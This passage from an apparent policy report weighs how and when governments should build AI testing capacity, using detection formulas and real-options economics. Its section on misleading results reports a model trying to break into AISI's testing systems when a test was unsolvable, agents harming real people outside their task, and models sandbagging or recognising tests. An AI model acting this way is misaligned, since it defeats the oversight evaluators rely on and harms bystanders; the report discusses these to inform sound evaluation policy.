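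Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real tests. They think the sensitivity of a real evaluation is hard to work out, and they leave a full case study to later work. The formula is therefore useful for comparing ways of building a test suite, but the 41% figure is not an estimate of the chance that a government will miss a dangerous model.

If models took four months to advance one level of danger, the weak suite in the first comparison would take six months on average to detect a crossing, and the strong suite two. With 4 to 7 months before open-weight models catch up, the weak suite would leave little or no time for patching.

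### Why a late start is expensive

Bova and colleagues conclude that the longer a government delays building good tests, the more it must invest, and in less time, to have even a moderate chance of detecting danger. One reason they give is that a late starter has less time to make its tests as sensitive. The other is that it has fewer past measurements to show how fast danger is rising, so it is less likely to aim its tests at the right level.

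For simplicity, the paper treats test-building as linear, with each dollar buying the same amount of sensitivity. On that assumption, a government that starts late could buy the same tests for the same total by spending faster, so the argument doesn't prove that starting late costs more overall. The main extra cost would come from poorly targeted spending.

An institute can hire and train only a limited number of people at once. Suppose that, however much money it has, it can add only 0.5 per period to its sensitivity just above the threshold. If it starts five periods before the crossing, it reaches a sensitivity of 2.5, and the chance that it still hasn't noticed the crossing by the time danger has risen one more level is exp(−2.5), or 8%. If it starts one period before, its sensitivity is 0.5 and the chance is exp(−0.5), or 61%. (The calculation leaves out any tests the institute adds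 after the crossing.) Under these constraints, a bigger budget can't fully make up for a late start.

Starting early doesn't help if the institute then stops investing in tests. Bova and colleagues simulate a testing programme whose funding falls as competition between AI companies intensifies. The early tests work well until AI becomes too capable for them to measure. The bias in their results then jumps, possibly just after people start to believe they understand the danger.

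### Tests near the frontier and tests of severe dangers

Bova and colleagues advise governments to split a fixed budget between tests close to the current estimate of AI's abilities and tests for much more severe dangers. The first kind shows how fast AI is approaching the threshold, and the second limits how long AI can be past it before anyone notices.

The formula shows what happens without a split. Suppose a government has the budget for an average sensitivity of 0.5 across all ten levels. If it spreads that sensitivity evenly, its average estimate is 3.2 when the true level reaches 5, and it has an 8% chance of missing the crossing. If it puts all the sensitivity below the threshold, its average estimate improves to 4.0, but it can never detect the crossing. If it puts all the sensitivity above the threshold, its chance of missing the crossing falls below 1%, but it detects no danger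 until AI has passed level 5.

Testers have begun to follow this advice. After Mythos completed an older AISI range in April 2026, the institute built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while the two newer models solved it in every completed run. Because the range was too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI could see a jump in capability that its older ranges might have hidden. The newer models have now saturated this range too, so AISI needs a harder one.

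The security company Irregular's tests leave more room to measure improvement in stronger models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on its hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, while neither model solved any of its "elite" challenges. A government using such a suite could track progress on the hard challenges and treat a first success on an elite one as a warning.

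Irregular's results also cast some doubt on the model's assumption that evaluators can rank tests on a single scale. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 30% of the medium ones, but a larger share of the hard ones than of the medium ones. Some of this may be chance, but it may also be that challenges which seem harder to people are not always harder for AI. If so, a government could build its "severe" tests at the wrong level of difficulty.

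### How far a result can mislead

A test that finds nothing shows only that this version of the model did not succeed with the amount of effort the testers put in. The Mythos version that completed both of AISI's older ranges was newer than the one the institute had tested before, and AISI notes that estimates can change without a new model release.

Testers can narrow this uncertainty by trying harder to bring out a model's dangerous capabilities. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber attack, to imitate what a malicious user might do after downloading it. Even then, gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model. This kind of test suits an irreversible decision like releasing a model's weights, because that decision should depend on what people could eventually do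 with the model.

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, which the formula leaves out. According to AISI's study of open-weight models, its ranges lack the active defenders and alarms that attackers would meet in a well-protected network. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security testing company Armadin, said testers are "very far away from measuring" whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. He said Armadin's own AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

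A model can also pass by cheating. AISI once made a mistake in setting up a cyber test that left it unsolvable, and the model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's testing systems. If such an attempt succeeded and went unnoticed, the testers would record an ability the model had not shown, although the break-in itself would be worrying evidence of a different ability.

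More troubling, a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that leading models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond strategically. The evidence that they sandbag unprompted is weaker. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, says that models could sandbag when prompted, but that AISI had not yet seen them do so spontaneously.

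That was the position in January, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from December, reports that several of the properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. Sandbagging would lower sensitivity in the formula most at the capability levels where governments most need it, because the models with the most dangerous capabilities would also be the best at hiding them.

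Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that testers need to see inside a model to detect whether it has recognised a test, because its written reasoning may not reveal this. It warns that without such access, governments may soon struggle to verify companies' claims that a model will stay under human control. Apollo would benefit from more access, but its argument is sound, because adding more questions will not solve the problem if a model can choose its answers to suit the tester.

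Sometimes a government has no test result because the developer doesn't share its model. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI in September 2026. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that until October, the US government had also been asking American developers not to share unreleased models with AISI.

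A government may get access to an open-weight model only after its release, when the decision can no longer be reversed. AISI, for example, planned to test Kimi K3 once its developer had made it public. The result could help defenders prepare but could not affect the release.

An institute can also have to pause its own tests. During an AISI cyber test, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet controls and added live monitoring. AISI reported the incident in August and resumed most testing around 1 October. A government that relies on a single institute should therefore expect gaps in testing.

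Finally, people may ignore a correct result. Bova and colleagues describe how a company facing a deadline might dismiss an early warning as a false alarm, then spend its remaining effort justifying that decision. It might also report risks only after adding safeguards, and go ahead however dangerous the model was without them.

OpenAI's decisions in August and September are evidence that companies sometimes act on warnings. But the public knows about these decisions because the company announced them, and people may never learn of a warning that a company quietly dismissed. Under the US executive order, the head of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside expert could catch a mistake.

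### Less investment, or better tests sooner?

This could be a reason to spend less on testing. In the opening example, a suite that detects 59% of dangerous models is worth 8.3 units instead of 14, and one that detects 20% is worth 2.8. Poor tests can even do harm if officials assume a model is safe because the tests found nothing.

If the chance that the model is dangerous is 10% instead of 5%, the expected harm from releasing it untested is 30 units. A sensible government with no test would therefore delay the release and lose 20 units. Suppose it has a test suite that misses 80% of dangerous models. If officials trust every clean result, their expected loss rises to 24.4 units, so they would have been better off with no test. If they understand how weak the suite is, they delay the release whatever the result, and the suite is worth nothing to them.

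But by the same arithmetic, a government gains from improving weak tests. In the original example, raising the detection rate from 59% to 91% (the rates for the weak and strong suites after their sensitivity drops) adds about 4.5 units for each new model the government has to judge. If money and time can improve tests that much, poor tests are a reason to invest earlier.

For cyber attack, they probably can. AISI went from its older ranges to Zero Energy in less than eight months. Sandbagging is a harder case, because researchers do not yet know how to detect it reliably. Money spent on more tests of the same kind would be largely wasted there, while research into models' internal workings and agreements for deeper access take a long time to pay off, which favours an early start. (A government might also gain by postponing some of this spending until methods improve.)

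A government can also get more from testing by making sure that officials act on the warnings. If a suite detects 59% of dangerous models but officials act on its warnings only half the time, it is worth about 4.1 units. Perfect tests would raise that to 7, but making sure that officials always act would raise it to 8.3 with the same tests. A government about to spend tens of millions of dollars a year on testing should therefore decide, before the first result comes in, who will act on it and what they will do.

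## When is it better to wait for more information than to build now?

A government that waits a year before building testing capacity may learn that it doesn't need the capacity yet, and can spend the money on something else. It may also learn that it needed the capacity already. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, first for forests and later for factories. Their theory of real options assigns a value, called option value, to being able to decide later.

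### Why irreversible choices need a higher bar

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a planner's choice between preserving and developing land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version of their model, which has two periods and treats development as irreversible. At the start of the second period, the planner learns what the land is worth. A planner who developed the land in the first period cannot use that knowledge.

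*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) found the same effect in plans for a Paris ring road that threatened public forests. Planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Economists call the gain from learning before deciding "quasi-option value". If A and B are the uncertain second-period benefits of developing and preserving, the gain is

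E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]),

where E means the average over all possible outcomes. A planner who knows the facts can pick the better option every time and expects E[max(A, B)]. One who must choose beforehand can only pick the option with the better average. The gain is never negative, because an informed planner can always make the choice the uninformed one would have made.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives three conditions for a gain from waiting: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Fisher points out that postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime.

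*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a firm deciding when to build a factory. The factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now has an expected net value of $300, so it passes the usual test that benefits should exceed costs. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected net value is $386 in today's money, which is $86 more.

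If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because it would lose more by missing a year of sales than it would gain by avoiding a bad investment.

### A worked example for testing capacity

The same method works for a government's test centre. In this invented example, a full build costs 100 units and is worth 300 if a dangerous capability is near, but nothing if it is far off. The two cases are equally likely. Waiting a year will reveal which is true, and the discount rate is 10%.

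Building now is worth 50 units (half of 300, minus 100). A government that waits will build only if the capability is near, and will then gain 200 units. Waiting is therefore worth 91 units (half of 200, discounted by one year), which is 41 more than building now.

Waiting is better only because of the information it brings. A government that waited a year and learned nothing would still build, but discounting would reduce its expected gain by 4.5 units, from 50 to 45.5. The information adds another 45.5 units to that.

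(Economists disagree about which of these figures to call the option value. Fisher treats Arrow and Fisher's measure, 45.5 here, as equivalent to the one in Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment under uncertainty, which is 41. The OECD, following later work by Traeger, considers them distinct but related. They are equal when a decision-maker who expected to learn nothing would have held off anyway.)

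So far, the only cost of opening the centre a year late has been a year's interest. But if the capability is near, a late centre will also miss some of the models it should have tested. The table shows how those missed tests affect the choice between building now and waiting. At even odds, building now is worth 50 units in every row.

| Share of the benefit lost by starting a year late | Value of waiting at even odds | Build now if the chance that the capability is near exceeds |
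|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 85% |
| 10% | 77 | 69% |
| 30% | 50 | 50% |
| 50% | 23 | 39% |
| 70% | 0 | 33% |

At even odds, the break-even point is a loss of 30%. A government that would lose more than that by starting late should build now, even though there is a 50% chance that it will waste all 100 units.

The example favors waiting because it assumes that a year will settle the question. Forecasters have reversed direction within months, so a government that followed them for a year could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. If a year's evidence instead points in the right direction three times out of four, waiting is worth 57 units when building later loses no value, and the break-even loss falls from 30% to about 7%. If the evidence is right less than 70% of the time, building now is better even when building later loses no value.

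A government that wants to wait should be able to name the evidence it expects to have in a year. For biology, this might be the result of a laboratory trial already under way. For cyber attacks, there is little left to learn about whether the capability is near, because models already have it.

### How far should benefits exceed costs?

In most real decisions, uncertainty doesn't disappear after a year. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) works out what to do when new information keeps arriving indefinitely. It opens with the example of a government considering a canal through the Everglades that would permanently damage the wetland.

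In this model, the value of a project, V, moves up and down at random. The government can build the project at any time by paying a fixed cost, I, which it can't recover. It needs to choose a threshold, V*, and build when V first reaches it.

A higher threshold means a larger net gain, V* − I, but probably a longer wait. McDonald and Siegel show that one unit received when the value reaches the threshold is worth (V/V*)^b today, on average. The number b measures how quickly the expected present value falls as the threshold rises. The government should therefore choose the V* that maximises

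(V* − I) × (V/V*)^b.

Raising V* by 1% increases the net gain by about V*/(V* − I) per cent and reduces its present value by about b per cent. At the best threshold these effects cancel out, so V*/(V* − I) = b. Rearranging gives

V* = I × b/(b − 1).

The value of the project must therefore exceed its cost by the factor b/(b − 1). Pindyck gives the formula for b as

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}.

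Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, which measures how much the project's value typically changes in a year. The payout, δ, is what the finished project would yield each year as a share of its value. A government forgoes this payout while it waits.

If the interest rate and payout rate are both 4%, r − δ is zero. With a volatility of 20%, σ² is 0.04 and 2r/σ² is 2. Then b = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2, and b/(b − 1) is also 2, so the government should build only when the project is worth at least twice its cost. Pindyck considers a volatility of 20% conservative for many projects.

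The next table applies the formula to other values, with interest still at 4%.

| Volatility | Payout 4% | Payout 8% | Payout 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.00 times the cost | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| 40% | 3.73 | 2.28 | 1.30 |

The margin by which benefits should exceed costs before a government builds testing capacity grows with uncertainty and shrinks as waiting forfeits more of the benefits. If the capacity would bring little benefit before 2040, waiting a year now forfeits almost nothing, and the government should require a very large margin. If it would do most of its good over the next three or four years, waiting a year forfeits about 30% of the benefits, and a modest margin is enough even when uncertainty is high. People who agree that AI timelines are very uncertain can therefore reach opposite conclusions about waiting if they disagree about how much a test centre would achieve in its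 first years.

McDonald and Siegel also consider projects that can lose all their value without warning, for example because a competitor launches a better product. In their calculation, this risk has the same effect as adding the yearly chance of the loss to the interest rate. With 4% interest, 20% volatility and no expected growth in value, a 10% yearly chance of a total loss lowers the hurdle from 2 to about 1.5. A test meant to inform a decision about releasing a model can similarly lose its value once the developer publishes the model's weights.

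The formula is a better guide to what should make a government build sooner or wait than to the exact multiple it should take from the table. Pindyck's main derivation assumes that investors can trade some asset whose price moves with the value of the project, and no such asset exists for a public test centre. Without one, the analyst has to choose a discount rate, and Pindyck notes that no theory determines the correct rate without restrictive assumptions about people's preferences. The model also assumes that value changes smoothly, whereas the apparent need for cyber tests jumped when Anthropic announced Mythos.

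### Build time can favour an early start or make it pointless

These calculations treat the capacity as ready as soon as the government pays for it, but a full build could take 18 months or longer. Suppose "near" in the worked example means the capability arrives in two years, and the 300 units of benefit are spread evenly over the three years after that. A centre that opens after the capability arrives would miss the benefit from the time before it opened.

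| Build time | Value of building now | Value of waiting a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50 | 91 | Wait |
| 1.5 years | 50 | 68 | Wait |
| 2 years | 50 | 45 | Build now |
| 2.5 years | 25 | 23 | Build now, by a small margin |
| 3 years | 0 | 0 | No gain either way |
| 4 years | −50 | 0 | Do not build |

If the centre takes one year to build, the government can wait for the answer and still open it on time, but if it takes two, the government has to start now. The case for building now weakens for longer builds, because the centre would open late even if work started immediately. A centre that took four years to build would miss two-thirds of the benefit and cost more than it was worth.

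Slow construction can therefore be a reason to look for a faster option instead of starting early. Cutting the build time from three years to two raises the value of building now from zero to 50 units, so the government could pay up to half the centre's original cost to save that year. It might do so by borrowing a secure site from another agency or by ordering the parts that take longest to arrive first.

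The economic literature on build time is also divided. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1985) studies projects that take several steps, can only be built so fast, and earn nothing until they are finished. The investor can change the pace of spending as news comes in. Majd and Pindyck find that this flexibility makes investors hold back even more when uncertainty rises, and that simply comparing benefits with costs could lead to serious overinvestment.

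Bar-Ilan and Strange reached a different result in 1996. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, modified their model to get an exact solution. In the modified model, uncertainty discourages investment if the lag between investing and operating is short. If the lag is long enough, some uncertainty encourages investment and only a lot discourages it. The longer the lag, the wider the range of uncertainty that encourages investment. One reason uncertainty can encourage investment is that an investor who waits for good news can't benefit from it until the lag is over.

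*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* describes a special case in which uncertainty doesn't change the best timing or size of an investment. This happens when the discount rate is zero and the lag between investing and finishing the build exceeds a certain length.

All of these models assume known odds, which governments don't have for AI. In *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, Delaney studies investors who don't know the odds and dislike that uncertainty. Not knowing the odds changes the point at which they should invest, but Delaney finds that a delay before the project starts operating can completely reverse this effect.

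A government therefore can't determine from theory alone whether a long build time is a reason to hurry. It depends on how much a testing centre would miss by opening late, which is probably more for biology than for cyber attacks.

### Harm that nobody can undo

In Arrow and Fisher's model, a developer can destroy land but can't restore it, so waiting is the cautious choice. With AI testing, both building and waiting can have irreversible results, since the government can't recover money it spends on testing capacity too early and may be unable to reverse the harm if it builds too late.

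The OECD describes the same problem in climate policy. Some people argue for postponing action because climate science is improving and money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered. But warming continues during the delay, and some of the damage may be permanent. Climate economists such as Charles Kolstad and Alistair and David Ulph have studied how irreversible spending and irreversible damage affect what governments should do before they know more.

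Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, explains that a government should start with less investment if it might be unable to reduce it later, and with more if it might be unable to increase it later. When it can do neither, the effect can be to raise or lower the best starting investment.

Spending on testing capacity is less irreversible than it looks, because most of it goes on salaries. The main exception is the secure site, but a government can choose an option that keeps the decision to buy one open. *Information Gains of the Policy Maker* (Denant-Boèmont and Hammiche, 2000) compares an irreversible motorway with a rail project that would let the government decide on the motorway later. Borrowing classified computers for a test centre could similarly let a government decide later whether to buy a secure site.

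Harm from an open-weight model is the hardest to reverse, because nobody can recall the model. In the worked example, this kind of harm would increase the share of the benefit lost by acting late. Governments should therefore be most reluctant to wait where developers are likely to publish a model's weights, or where defences take years to prepare.

### Information that comes only from building

The case for waiting also assumes that information will arrive whether or not the government invests. That assumption is reasonable for a firm deciding whether to build a widget factory, since the price of widgets will change even if the firm does nothing.

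Pindyck later studied projects whose cost is more uncertain than their benefits, using nuclear power stations as an example. An outsider can watch the prices of steel and labour, but how much work a project needs becomes clear only during construction. Waiting doesn't reduce uncertainty about the work. More of this uncertainty can be a reason to start sooner, because the builder can stop if the project turns out to be too expensive and finish it if it turns out to be cheap.

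Much of what a government doesn't know about testing is of this second kind. It can't easily use forecasts to find out whether it can hire the staff, how long security clearances will take or whether developers will trust it with unreleased models. AISI discovered some of the weaknesses in its internet controls only when its own tests caused an incident.

A government that waits can learn from other countries' mistakes. AISI publishes a good deal about its methods, and a small country might save money by letting AISI solve the hardest technical problems first. But that country can't learn from AISI how its own civil service will perform, and it may not see the most sensitive results. The published version of METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, is heavily redacted.

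A government that waits to learn whether a capability is near also depends on someone running the tests. If developers and independent evaluators run them and publish the results, the government can learn at little cost. If they don't, a government that delays testing until it has better evidence may also delay that evidence.

A government can also keep postponing the decision to build. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* uses the value of waiting to explain why businesses sometimes cut investment at the same time. After an event with unclear long-term effects, businesses temporarily do better to wait until they know more. In AI, events like this have come every few months, and in 2026 they included Mythos and METR's estimate of a speed-up at Anthropic. A government that waited to understand each one might never build anything, so a decision to wait should include a date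 for reconsidering it.

### When is ready capacity worth its yearly cost?

When a government faces a risk that continues from year to year and has no particular piece of evidence to wait for, it needs only a simpler rule to decide whether to keep testing capacity ready.

Suppose a dangerous capability has the same chance, p, of arriving each year. If it arrives before the government has any testing capacity, the country suffers a loss, D, that testing would have prevented, and the government then builds the capacity anyway. Building it costs I, running it costs c a year, and the interest rate is r.

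By putting off construction for a year, the government saves the interest on the building cost, rI, and a year's running costs, c. It does not save I itself, because it will have to pay that eventually. In exchange, it accepts a chance p of losing D. It should therefore have the capacity ready now if

pD > rI + c.

Until the capability arrives, the government faces the same choice every year. If being ready is worthwhile this year, it will be worthwhile next year too, unless the government's estimate of the risk or the costs changes.

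Suppose testing capacity costs $100 million to build and $84 million a year to run, which is IFP's figure for an equipped centre. At an interest rate of 5%, the total is $89 million a year, including $5 million in interest. If the dangerous capability has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the capacity is worth having when it would avoid a loss of more than $890 million on arrival.

The break-even loss depends heavily on the forecast. For someone who thinks there is an even chance of arrival by 2030, the yearly chance is about 16% and the break-even loss is $560 million. For someone who thinks there is an even chance by 2050, the yearly chance is a little under 3% and the break-even loss is about $3.1 billion. Their forecasts are 20 years apart, but both would support the centre if they thought it could prevent a loss of $4 billion.

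D is the loss that testing would prevent, which is less than the total harm. If tests detect 59% of dangerous models and officials act on half of the warnings, the government prevents about 30% of the harm that a perfect system would. At a 10% yearly chance, the centre is worthwhile only if a perfect system could prevent about $3 billion of harm. A government with weak tests or no plan for using them can therefore justify the same budget only if the danger is much larger.

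The building cost, I, has little effect on the break-even loss. If testing capacity became useless once the dangerous capability had arrived, the government would not build after a late warning, so waiting would also give it a probability p of saving I. The rule would then be pD > (r + p)I + c, and the break-even loss would rise from $890 million to $990 million. Doubling the building cost in the original rule, as a crude allowance for option value, would raise the break-even loss only to $940 million.

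This is because $84 million of the $89 million is running costs, which the government can stop paying later. For investments that can be undone, *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* recommends comparing this year's net revenue with this year's cost of capital, and shows that uncertainty then doesn't affect when to invest. The high thresholds for investing in McDonald and Siegel's model therefore apply much more to the secure site than to the staff.

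The reasons for waiting apply to staff to some extent. Pindyck notes that hiring is partly irreversible because workers are expensive to recruit, train and dismiss. A government that expected to close its testing institute after a year would waste much of what it spent assembling the team.

The rule also leaves out build time. If the centre takes 18 months to build, it can't help before then, so the government should use the chance of arrival in the year after it opens. That chance may be higher than this year's if AI is improving quickly. In that case, the government should start building before the current yearly risk would justify a finished centre.

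### Slowing AI is a separate decision

Economists have also studied how uncertainty should affect AI regulation, but mostly by asking how fast society should adopt AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that raises productivity in many industries but may also cause harm. In the model, society gradually learns how serious the risks are.

Acemoglu and Lensman's "Regulating Transformative Technologies" finds that society should usually adopt the technology slowly at first and then speed up. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption, because there is more to lose if the technology proves harmful. Companies adopt too quickly when they don't bear all the costs of the damage. A single rule for every industry helps, but generally doesn't fully correct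 this.

Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes a policy of taxing machine learning and restricting its use in particular industries. These measures would directly limit what companies can do with AI, whereas testing capacity does not restrict anyone until a government acts on the results.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, also asks how fast society should adopt AI when it does not yet know the harms. A delay gives people time to study the harms if they can be studied in advance, but it postpones the evidence if the harms appear only when large numbers of people use the technology.

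Gans also points to the harm uncertain regulation can do. Galasso and Luo found that patenting in medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability law for implants would be extended. A government that threatens restrictions without saying when it will impose them could similarly discourage useful AI products. Merely hiring evaluators would not have the same effect, although a developer might worry about what they will find.

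Both models date from 2024, before Mythos and before the US government began asking developers to stagger releases. Neither includes a testing institute. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns as time passes, and the government decides how much of the technology to allow in the meantime. A testing institute would instead change how quickly society learns.

A government may reasonably want strong evidence before it restricts AI, because restrictions can deprive people of useful products. That caution is not a reason to delay building testing capacity, which costs far less and helps provide the evidence. Testing can also show that a restriction is unnecessary, so people who want faster adoption have a reason to support it.

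A government that decides to slow AI down has even more reason to test it. In the worked example, waiting a year was worth 91 units if the government learned the truth and 45.5 if it learned nothing. If AI development paused and nobody tested the models, the result would be closer to the second case, because the delay would hurt companies and their customers while regulators learned little about whether it was needed.

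## How large should the first investment be?

A government can pay for a small first stage of a test centre now and keep the option to enlarge it later. The main benefit is being able to expand quickly if it learns that it should. Whether this is better than building the whole centre now or waiting depends on how much the first stage costs and how much time it saves.

### Stronger columns in a parking garage

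de Neufville, Scholtes and Wang (2006), in *Real Options by Spreadsheet*, work through a case based on the car parks at Bluewater, a commercial centre in England. Planners expect drivers to want 750 spaces on opening day and about 750 more over the next decade. Each level holds 200 cars, each occupied space earns $10,000 a year, and higher levels cost more to build. If the forecast were certain, the best garage would have six levels. Its net present value (future income minus all costs, in today's money) would be $6.24 million.

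Because the forecast is uncertain, de Neufville and colleagues simulated 2,000 futures in which demand could be up to 50% higher or lower than forecast. The average value of the six-level garage fell to $2.87 million. The owner earns nothing from drivers turned away when the garage is full but still has to pay for the land and concrete when it is half empty, so the gains from high demand don't make up for the losses from low demand.

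The alternative is to build four levels on columns strong enough to carry more. The stronger columns add 5%, or about $0.7 million, to the initial construction cost. The owners then add a level whenever demand has exceeded capacity for two years in a row.

| | Six levels at once | Four levels with strong columns |
|---|---|---|
| Initial investment | $22.74 million | $14.48 million |
| Average net present value | $2.87 million | $5.12 million |
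| Value in nearly the worst simulated future | −$24.68 million | −$12.62 million |
| Value in nearly the best simulated future | $13.78 million | $14.80 million |

A small garage without the strong columns would also have avoided the largest losses, but it could never have made much money. The columns let the owners profit when demand is high.

Staging also lets builders apply what they have learned to later stages. The Portuguese government paid for extra steel so that a bridge over the Tagus could one day carry trains. Engineers added the railway many years later and could design it to fit the urban rail system that existed by then. A testing institute that delays writing its hardest tests benefits in the same way, because it can write them for the models that exist at that point.

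The garage example favors starting small in two ways. Its figures imply that adding a level later costs no more than building it at the start. The owners also lose only a parking fee when a driver finds the garage full, whereas a government that can't test a dangerous model in time could lose far more.

### A first stage for the test centre

In the two-period example used earlier, a full build costs 100 units and is worth 300 if a dangerous capability is near and nothing if it is far off. The government could instead spend 20 units on a first stage now, learn next year which case is true, and spend another 80 to finish if the capability is near. This assumes, for now, that the first stage lets the government expand fast enough to keep the whole benefit.

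If the capability is near, expanding yields 220 units next year, worth 200 today at a 10% discount rate. With a 50% chance that it is near, the expected value is 100 units, or 80 after subtracting the 20 spent on the first stage. Building everything now is worth 50, and so is waiting if a late start loses 30% of the benefit.

If p is the chance that the capability is near, the three plans are worth

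- full build: 300p − 100
- first stage: 200p − 20
- waiting: 100p

The first stage is therefore the best plan whenever p is between 20% and 80%. Below 20%, the government will probably never expand the centre, so it does better to keep its 20 units. Above 80%, it will very likely need the whole centre, so it gains little from building in stages. Two ministers who put the chance at 25% and 75% could both vote for the first stage.

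This result depends heavily on the assumption that the first stage preserves the whole benefit. The table relaxes it.

| Share of the benefit that the first stage preserves | Value at even odds | First stage is best if the chance of a near arrival is |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 20% to 80% |
| 90% | 66 | 28% to 63% |
| 80% | 53 | 44% to 52% |
| 78% or less | 50 or less | Never |

Cost overruns matter much less. At even odds, an expansion that preserves the whole benefit could cost 146 units instead of 80 before the first stage lost its advantage, so a government can afford to pay a good deal extra for a fast expansion.

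The example also assumes that the government learns the truth within a year. If the evidence is right only three times out of four, the first stage is worth 46 units even when it preserves everything, and building the whole centre now is slightly better. A first stage that runs tests may improve the evidence, which is a reason to prefer a small working team to plans alone.

### Starting with the slowest parts

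The share of the benefit that a first stage preserves depends on how long the remaining work takes. Suppose, as in one of the earlier variants, that a near capability arrives in two years and that the benefit of testing is spread evenly over the three years after that. A full build of 23 months would finish just in time if it began today. If the government waited a year, the centre would open 11 months late and miss about 30% of the benefit.

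With a first stage in place, the government decides after 12 months whether to expand. If the remaining work takes another 12 months, the centre opens on time. If it takes 19 months, the centre preserves about 80% of the benefit, and the first stage is barely worthwhile. If it takes 20 months, the first stage is not worth its cost, whatever the odds. To justify its cost of 20 units, the first stage therefore has to cut the remaining build time from 23 months to at most 19, and preferably to 12.

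When teams can work on several parts at once, the slowest unfinished part determines the opening date. Suppose a secure site and a full team would each take 18 months. A government that hired the whole team but did nothing about the site would still be 18 months from its first test on its own site. A scaled-down version of everything is therefore usually the wrong first stage, because it would spend money on parts the government could get quickly anyway, such as rented computing, and leave the slow ones nearly as slow as before.

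The Federation of American Scientists follows this logic by scheduling procurement of the secure site for the first six months of its plan, long before construction. In the same period, officials would draw up protocols for getting access to a model in an emergency.

By the same reasoning, the first stage should include a core technical team, security clearances for more people than the team currently employs, and agreements with developers. It could also include the half of a laboratory trial in which novices work without AI, because those results go out of date slowly. Building the site, buying chips and writing most of the hardest test questions can wait.

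In this example, each month of delay costs about 8 units if the capability is near. With an even chance that it is near, the expected cost is roughly 4 units a month. A government could therefore reasonably pay a fifth of the first stage's price to bring the opening forward by a month.

### Capacity held in reserve

Some of these arrangements are promises of help that the government pays for in full only if it uses the help. As part of a much larger programme, *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) suggests a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts who would advise the US government in an emergency. Winter and Bullock both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation.

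The government would need more than a list of names. Many of the best candidates work for AI companies, which would want them in the same emergency, and some would have to judge their employer's model or a rival's. The government would need to resolve conflicts of interest and arrange clearances beforehand, and it should probably call people up for a few days each year so that they know the systems.

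Governments can also hold legal powers in reserve. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from CNAS, a Washington defence think tank, recommends that officials prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary cooperation fails. One option is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry. But most of that law has to be renewed periodically. CNAS points out that those parts lapsed on 30 September 2025 and that Congress had not renewed them a month later. The government therefore could not have used the law to demand information in October.

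CNAS suggests federally funded research and development centres as a source of staff and facilities. These are independent institutions that work for the government under long-term agreements and can see data that ordinary contractors cannot. There were 44 in November 2025, and the Commerce Department already has one for cybersecurity, run by the MITRE Corporation. A testing institute could use that centre to take on outside specialists without recruiting each one as a civil servant. CNAS warns that secrecy limits how much of the work can be done outside the government.

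Computing is the easiest part to arrange. The Federation of American Scientists proposes borrowed machines for CAISI and also suggests exploring a national pilot programme for reserve computing to cover surges in demand.

Reserves deteriorate if nobody uses them. CNAS notes that the US plan for responding to major cyber incidents, first published in 2016, went eight years without a substantive revision. The Cyber Response Group, a committee of senior officials from across the national security agencies, has done better by meeting regularly between crises. When Russian hackers broke into government networks through SolarWinds software in 2020, the group could set up an operational response through an existing structure.

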